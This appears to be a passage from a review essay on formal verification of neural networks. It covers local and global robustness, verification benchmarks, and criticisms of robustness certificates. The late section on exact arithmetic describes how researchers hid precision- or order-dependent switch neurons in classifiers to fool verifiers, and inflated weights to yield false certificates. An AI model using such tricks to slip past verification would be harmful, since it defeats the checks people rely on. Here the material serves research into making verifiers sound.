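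Local robustness produces a large supply of verification problems. Ladner and colleagues describe a 2026 benchmark whose proposer started with six image classifiers and 10,000 test images for each. This gave 60,000 robustness problems without the proposer having to decide separately what each image required. The leading verifier failed to settle 2,994 of them within 1,000 seconds each. By contrast, Katz and colleagues had ten properties for the aircraft networks, and each required some knowledge of how aircraft should avoid each other.

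### Small neighbourhoods and cheaper proofs

Robustness queries are also often easier to solve, because many ReLUs can't change state within a small ball. In the one-input network from the first section, none of the four ReLUs can switch between active and inactive when x₀ = 0 and δ = 1. The network is linear on that interval, so one calculation answers the query. One ReLU can switch at δ = 1.25, two at δ = 1.75 and three at δ = 3, so a solver that tries every combination of states would need two, four and eight calculations respectively.

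Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen state as a general rule that the computation needed for complete verification grows exponentially with the number of units that can still switch. The total number of units matters less, as in the large MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues verified.

The aircraft results show the same effect. At point 5, reducing the radius from 0.1 to 0.01 cut the time from about four hours to six seconds, a factor of more than 2,400. The pattern holds for proofs but not always for counterexamples, because a solver can stop as soon as it finds one. At point 1, Reluplex found a counterexample at δ = 0.05 in 24 seconds but took 609 seconds to prove robustness at the smaller radius of 0.025.

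A controller property often covers a much larger set of inputs than a local robustness property does, such as every encounter with large vertical separation. Reluplex timed out on property 7, which Katz and colleagues attribute to the property's large input domain and to the particular network. Property 6, about consistent advice in one region, took 50 hours. Local robustness took less computation to check, which gave researchers a practical reason to study it, whatever they thought of its importance. In the September paper, Katz and colleagues report that Reluplex could check local robustness on networks with several hundred units, but could check global robustness, which covers a whole region of inputs, only on networks with a few dozen.

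### Other causes of the growth in verification

Other changes at about the same time might explain the turn without adversarial examples. One was the spread of ReLU networks. A solver can represent a ReLU exactly, so it doesn't need the boxes that Pulina and Tacchella used to approximate their S-shaped activation function. This made networks easier to verify, but it helped with calculating output ranges as much as with proving robustness. Dutta and colleagues, for example, used exact descriptions of ReLUs to calculate the output ranges of controllers.

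Interest in self-driving cars and autonomous aircraft also grew. Both papers by Katz and colleagues mention these vehicles early on, as does the paper by Dutta and colleagues. Vehicles gave researchers a reason to want proofs, but many of the proofs they needed were about controllers. Vehicles became connected to local robustness partly through adversarial examples. In September 2017, Katz and colleagues argued that attackers can fool networks in the real world, which makes robustness a concern for vehicles that use these networks.

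Better solvers are a less convincing explanation. Katz and colleagues gave existing solvers eight simple queries about two of the aircraft networks, with a limit of four hours. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear programs and related problems, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each in at most 93 seconds. General-purpose solvers were evidently not yet good enough, so researchers who wanted to verify networks had to build special ones. Dutta and colleagues later combined a solver of Gurobi's type with a gradient-based search and handled networks with more than 6,000 neurons. Interest in verification seems more likely to have led to better solvers than the other way round.

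All three changes would have encouraged many kinds of verification, but none explains why researchers would choose a small ball around a single image. Adversarial examples explain that choice directly, which is a fairly strong argument that their discovery shaped the choice of property. But the argument rests on a handful of papers and on reasoning about what would have happened without the discovery. Without it, researchers might have reached local robustness more slowly, perhaps by way of Pulina and Tacchella's local safety.

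### Controller verification continued

In 2018, Dutta and colleagues were still working on the same type of property that Pulina and Tacchella had checked in 2010. Given a set of inputs, their tool Sherlock calculates the range of a network's outputs to within a chosen tolerance. They wanted to catch controller outputs that could lock a robotic arm or push a car's throttle past its rated limit. They also used the ranges to study a controller together with a model of the machine it controls, as Scheibler and colleagues had done for the cart and pole.

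Dutta and colleagues knew about adversarial examples. They wrote that networks are very sensitive to slight changes in their inputs and that this creates a pressing need for formal guarantees. They listed the robustness of classifiers as another use for output ranges, but chose to focus on controllers.

Whether a team cites adversarial examples therefore doesn't predict which property it will verify. The type of network predicts this better. Katz and colleagues could specify correct behaviour using a look-up table and rules for avoiding collisions, and Dutta and colleagues could use models of physical machines. Bastani and colleagues and Huang and colleagues worked with image classifiers, for which nobody could write down the correct behaviour. Adversarial examples mainly gave researchers a property to prove about image classifiers, and seem to have drawn few researchers away from controllers.

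### What verifiers work on now

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, gives a rough picture of the field today. Its problems come in sets called benchmarks, each made up of individual instances. The table below sorts the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026 and those in the previous year's report, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*:

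| Type of problem | Benchmarks, 2025 | Benchmarks, 2026 | Instances, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image classifiers, changes to pixel values | 6 | 7 | 903 |
| Image classifiers, other changes, such as camera movement | 2 | 2 | 172 |
| Controllers and control systems | 4 | 7 | 488 |
| Everything else | 13 | 14 | 2,055 |
| Total | 25 | 30 | 3,618 |

The 2026 report doesn't describe seven of its benchmarks, so their place in the table depends on their names and the few details given. The last group is very mixed. It includes networks that predict power flows, estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts or help run databases, as well as two benchmarks that test the verifiers for errors.

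By this count, local robustness of image classifiers in its original form makes up just under a quarter of the 2026 competition, by either benchmarks or instances. A broader definition would also include the camera-movement group and two benchmarks in the last group. One of the two contains 1,080 instances, each testing whether a sentence classifier's label stays the same throughout a box that contains reworded versions of a sentence, which is much the same idea applied to text. The other tests whether an object detector still finds an object when the image changes slightly. With these additions, local robustness accounts for 11 of the 30 benchmarks but about 62% of the instances.

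The competition gives every benchmark equal weight in the final score, so the number of benchmarks reflects what the organisers reward better than the number of instances does. The number of instances depends heavily on how many a proposer can generate. The sentence benchmark alone supplies 30% of the instances, while a benchmark on safety certificates for control systems has only 12.

The share of the competition's benchmarks that concern the local robustness of image classifiers fell from six of 12 in 2022 to nine of 30 in 2026. The 2022 count includes one benchmark whose allowed input changes do not form a norm ball. Research papers may have changed less. In 2025, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen wrote that most robustness verifiers still focus on L∞ balls around individual inputs, though their statement does not cover verifiers built for other properties.

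These counts can't show that adversarial examples caused the turn toward local robustness. They describe the field more than a decade after the discovery, when a researcher might choose image robustness because the data are free or because rival tools report results on it. The competition's benchmarks also aren't a random sample of what people need to verify. Teams that entered a verifier, or their members, proposed six of the seven pixel benchmarks. This fits the idea that robustness spread partly because it gives tool builders convenient test problems.

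The competition's old file format may also have limited the use of other kinds of property. It couldn't express a relation between several networks or several runs of the same network. One benchmark, about a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, needed extra layers in its network because the format couldn't directly compare the network's output with its input. A new format introduced in 2026 removes many of these limits. Three of that year's five new benchmarks concern controllers, and all three are available only in the new format. Two of the three are based on the ACAS Xu networks.

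The original ACAS Xu properties also remain in the competition, as 186 instances with a time limit of 116 seconds each. In 2017, Reluplex took days on some of them.

VNN-COMP also understates the amount of work on controllers, because they have their own competition. It tests closed-loop behaviour, in which a network repeatedly controls a machine and receives new measurements from it. Sasaki and colleagues describe it as complementary to VNN-COMP, which mostly tests networks on their own. The controller competition is much smaller, with four tools and 12 benchmarks in 2026, compared with 13 tools and 30 benchmarks in VNN-COMP.

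## Objections to local robustness as a safety property

Kuper was enthusiastic about robustness in 2016, but wrote in *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”* that checking only one input and its surroundings "seems like a pretty big limitation". This limitation applies to every verifier of local robustness, not only to DLV.

### Inputs that nobody has listed

A classifier should be robust near every natural image it will receive, but Goodfellow and Papernot pointed out that nobody can list those images in advance. A proof for one image also covers few others. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen found that the two closest images in the MNIST test set are 0.33 apart in the L∞ norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and that most images are much further from their nearest neighbour. A proof of robustness within δ = 0.1 of one test image therefore covers no other image in the test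 set.

As a partial remedy, Katz and colleagues suggested checking points drawn at random from a distribution that resembles the real inputs. If 300 images drawn this way were all proved robust, the same calculation as for random points inside a ball would give 95% confidence that at least 99% of images from that distribution are robust.

Random sampling works better for choosing starting images than for testing changes inside a ball, where an attacker can aim for the tiny part that the sample missed. Only the starting images are sampled, and the proof covers every change of up to δ to each one. But the estimate from the sample no longer holds if the attacker also picks the starting image, or if the images in use come from a different distribution than the sampled ones.

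Sampling requires many proofs, so Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen built BaVerLy, a tool that shares work between them. It follows each ball separately through the first layers of the network and then handles similar balls together. If the joint proof fails, the tool checks the ball that seems responsible on its own and continues with the rest. On sets of 100 images from one class, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as checking the balls one by one, and in the best case it cut the total time from about 24 hours to 6. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen acknowledge, however, that it guarantees nothing about balls outside the set.

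### Global robustness

Katz and colleagues also proposed a property that covers a whole region of inputs at once. Write C(N, x, ℓ) for the score that network N gives label ℓ at input x. N is (δ, ε)-globally robust in a region D when

for all x₁ and x₂ in D with ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ δ, and every label ℓ, |C(N, x₁, ℓ) − C(N, x₂, ℓ)| < ε.

A counterexample is now a pair of inputs, so the solver needs a copy of the network for each, which doubles the number of ReLUs. The region D is also much larger than a small ball, so fewer ReLUs are certain to stay in one state. For these two reasons, Reluplex was limited to a few dozen nodes here.

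The definition limits how fast the scores change, but the label can still change. In the one-input network from the first section, the score g never changes by more than 3 per unit, so two inputs 0.1 apart have scores that differ by at most 0.3. The network is therefore (0.1, 0.31)-globally robust over its whole range, even though it mislabels a pocket of inputs near −1.5. To guarantee that the label stays the same within δ of an input, we also need to know that the label's score at that input exceeds every other score by at least 2ε.

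Requiring the same label for every nearby pair would be too strict. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, note that no useful classifier could pass, because two inputs on either side of a class border can be as close as one likes. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) avoids the problem by considering only confident answers. Let conf(x) be the softmax probability of the top label. The requirement is that

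for all x and y with ‖x − y‖ ≤ δ and conf(x) > τ, N(x) = N(y).

Athavale and colleagues call this the asymmetric version and add a symmetric one, which applies only when conf(y) > τ as well. Suppose a network is 95% confident that an image shows a dog, and a small change makes it answer "cat" with 60% confidence. At τ = 0.8, this violates the asymmetric version but not the symmetric one. The symmetric version is weaker, but it makes sense if the operator rejects any answer below 80% confidence.

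The earlier method had handled at most 15 ReLUs. Athavale and colleagues' tool, TwoSafe, analyses both copies of the network together and bounds the difference between them directly. They tried it on a network that has 500 ReLUs and recognises activities such as walking from 561 sensor inputs. TwoSafe took 11 seconds to prove the symmetric property at τ = 0.9 over the entire input space, for changes of up to 1/200 of each sensor's range. It found a counterexample at τ = 0.6.

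Proving the symmetric property at τ = 0.6 for an aircraft network with 300 ReLUs took almost two hours, even though the changes were a tenth as large and the proof covered only part of the input space. The proof may also be vacuous, since a network that never reaches the required confidence satisfies the property automatically. Athavale and colleagues found inputs that reach this confidence in all their networks except this one.

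Larger networks can be verified only if the region is smaller. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues verified global robustness on image classifiers with up to 9,518 neurons. But the "global" region for those classifiers was a small box around one image, so Kuper's objection applies again. Their tool and the one it builds on together solved 319 of 817 problems, including some on aircraft networks.

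Another option is to let the network decline to answer. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a critique of robustness certificates, describes classifiers that give any two inputs within δ of each other the same label unless they abstain on at least one of them. The one-input network would satisfy this at δ = 0.2 if it abstained whenever g(x) was between −0.3 and 0.3. It would then abstain on the whole pocket, because g falls only to −0.25 there. But it would also abstain on every input from 2.8 to 5.2, around the ordinary border at 4.

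### The choice of radius and norm

Verifiers use small balls because people agree that every image in them deserves the same label. Goodfellow and Papernot call these neighbourhoods "somewhat arbitrary and conservative", since the full set of images that deserve the label is presumably larger and less regular in shape. Moving a handwritten 7 one pixel to the right leaves it just as readable, but pixels at the edge of the stroke can go from black to white, the largest possible change in the L∞ norm. Brightening a photograph by 30 levels out of 255 takes it outside a ball of radius 20. A classifier could therefore be robust in every ball checked and still misclassify images when the lighting changes.

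A ball can also be too large, because the label ought to change near a true border between two classes. Katz and colleagues' variant that limits changes in score handles this case better. N is (δ, ε)-locally robust at x₀ when

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ, and every label ℓ, |C(N, x, ℓ) − C(N, x₀, ℓ)| < ε.

At x₀ = 4, on the ordinary border of the one-input network, local robustness fails for every positive δ. But the score changes by only 0.025 within a distance of 0.1, so the network passes the variant with δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.03. At x₀ = 0 with δ = 1.5, the score falls from 1 to −0.25, so the network fails the variant for any ε up to 1.25. The variant therefore allows the gentle border but still detects the pocket. However, the user has to choose ε as well as δ, and Katz and colleagues left how to choose them as an open problem.

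*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general answer to the complaint about norms by letting the user specify which altered inputs are admissible, how to measure their distance from the original, and what counts as a failure. The user can choose a norm ball, but could instead allow changes in brightness or partly covered objects. The verification competition's benchmarks on camera movement follow the same idea. Under this approach, someone has to decide which changes matter for each application, which loses some of the convenience that made local robustness popular.

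### A network that always answers "cat"

A network that labels every image "cat" with the same scores is locally robust at every image and for every δ. It also satisfies all the global definitions. Cullen and colleagues use a similar constant classifier to show that a robustness certificate doesn't imply a correct answer.

Robust accuracy guards against this because it counts only images that the network labels correctly. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, reports verified robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and a certifier can prove robust. The network that always answers "cat" would score 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. An MNIST classifier in Murray's experiments scored 95.40%.

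If the classifier labels x₀ correctly, and a person would give every image in the ball that same label, then a robustness proof shows that the classifier is correct on the whole ball. But drawing this conclusion requires knowing that the label at x₀ is right. Researchers know this for a labelled test set, but the operator of a deployed classifier usually doesn't.

### Attackers outside the ball

Cullen and colleagues argue that this gap matters for security. The operator sees only the image that arrives, which an attacker may already have altered. Altered images can have certificates too, so a certificate doesn't show that an image is genuine. In the one-input network, for example, x = −1.5 is an adversarial example, yet the label stays the same for 1/12 on either side of it.

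A certificate for the received image is still useful if the operator knows how far the attacker could have moved the image. If the attacker moved it by no more than the certified radius, the original lies within that radius of the received image, so the classifier gives both the same label. An attacker who moved the input from 0 to −1.5 moved it 18 times the radius certified at −1.5, so that certificate does not cover the original.

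Real attackers may not keep to the certified limit. They can rotate or shift an image, or make changes that are small in a different norm. Cullen and colleagues point out that a certificate may cover much less in another norm. Murray's MNIST certificates have a Euclidean radius of 0.3, but they guarantee an L∞ radius of only about 0.011, which is 28 times smaller and less than three steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Similarly, an L∞ certificate with a radius of 0.1 doesn't cover the saliency-map attack, which turns a few pixels fully on.

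A certificate can help an attacker, because it shows where not to search. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

They also consider the reply that partial protection is better than none. They accept that partial protection improves security, but think people who hear the word "guarantee" are likely to neglect other defences, and they warn of "security theater". They support their claims about certificates with examples and two theorems, but offer no experiment or survey showing that users are misled.

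### Proofs about exact arithmetic

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that an attacker can exploit the difference between a verifier's exact arithmetic and the rounding in a deployed network. They found inputs that disproved a complete verifier's robustness claims.

Szász and colleagues hid a switch in an MNIST classifier that turned malicious behaviour on or off depending on the precision of the arithmetic. The switch was a neuron that computed 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The result is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, where 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. The classifier labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

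Other switches depended on the order in which the computer added numbers, which can vary with the hardware and software. One network running on a graphics processor was 98.11% accurate when given images in batches of ten, but 0.11% accurate when given them one at a time.

Szász and colleagues then tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers on the altered networks. All ten missed the precision switch and the hardest of the three order switches, though none of the computing set-ups in the study triggered that order switch. Szász and colleagues think a verifier can avoid such mistakes only by making strong assumptions about the deployed system. Ideally, it would follow that system's exact order of operations, precision and rounding rules.

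Because they designed these networks to deceive verifiers, their results don't show how often ordinary networks are affected. Murray's experiments give a better idea, because they tested the certifier from *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025). Those three had formally verified it after finding exploitable errors in earlier certifiers. Like the guarantee that follows from Szegedy and colleagues' argument, the certifier relies on a Lipschitz constant computed from the layer norms. That constant usually overestimates how fast the scores can change, which leaves a spare margin that might absorb any rounding errors.

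A network certified as locally robust is not always robust. Murray found false certificates for three ordinary networks, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. A search among ordinary 8-bit images found none at the radii researchers normally use.

Murray then altered each network by adding a huge constant to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this would change almost nothing, but it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered MNIST network still labelled 98.33% of test images correctly. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images, and at least 24 of those certificates were false.

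To fix this, Murray developed a certifier that also bounds how far rounding could move the scores anywhere in the ball. It rejected every false certificate from these experiments, at some cost in verified robust accuracy on the ordinary networks:

| Network | False certificates found, ordinary weights | False certificates found, altered weights | Verified robust accuracy, exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | Using measured rounding errors |
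| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0 | 24 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0 | 204 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 370 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The first two columns count the false certificates found at the normal radii, and the search could have missed some. The last column comes from running each network in 64-bit arithmetic beforehand to measure its rounding errors. This recovered more than half the loss on CIFAR-10. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the Python program that issues the certificates is unverified.

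Another approach is to verify the program code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) calls the results of earlier attempts mixed, and Murray notes that tools for this still handle only small networks.

Rounding is a problem for any property that a verifier proves about an idealised network. A proof that a robot arm stays in its safe region, or that an aircraft controller never gives certain advice, could fail for the same reason. Rounding is therefore a reason to improve verifiers and to state which arithmetic a proof covers, but it does not justify preferring another property to local robustness.

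### Why the property is still worth checking

Local robustness is either true or false for a given network, input, norm and δ, and counterexamples are easy to check. Few descriptions of safe behaviour for an image classifier are as definite. The objections mostly concern what people infer from a proof, such as safety against rotations or correctness on new images, rather than the proof itself.

Many stronger properties also require local robustness. If a network satisfies the asymmetric version of global robustness at some δ, it must be δ-locally robust at every input where its confidence exceeds τ. If all the images in a ball have the same correct label and the network labels them correctly, it must be locally robust there. A sign reader that recognises stop signs in rain, at dusk and from an angle must also recognise one after tiny changes to its pixels, so a single adversarial example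 in a small ball disproves the larger claim.
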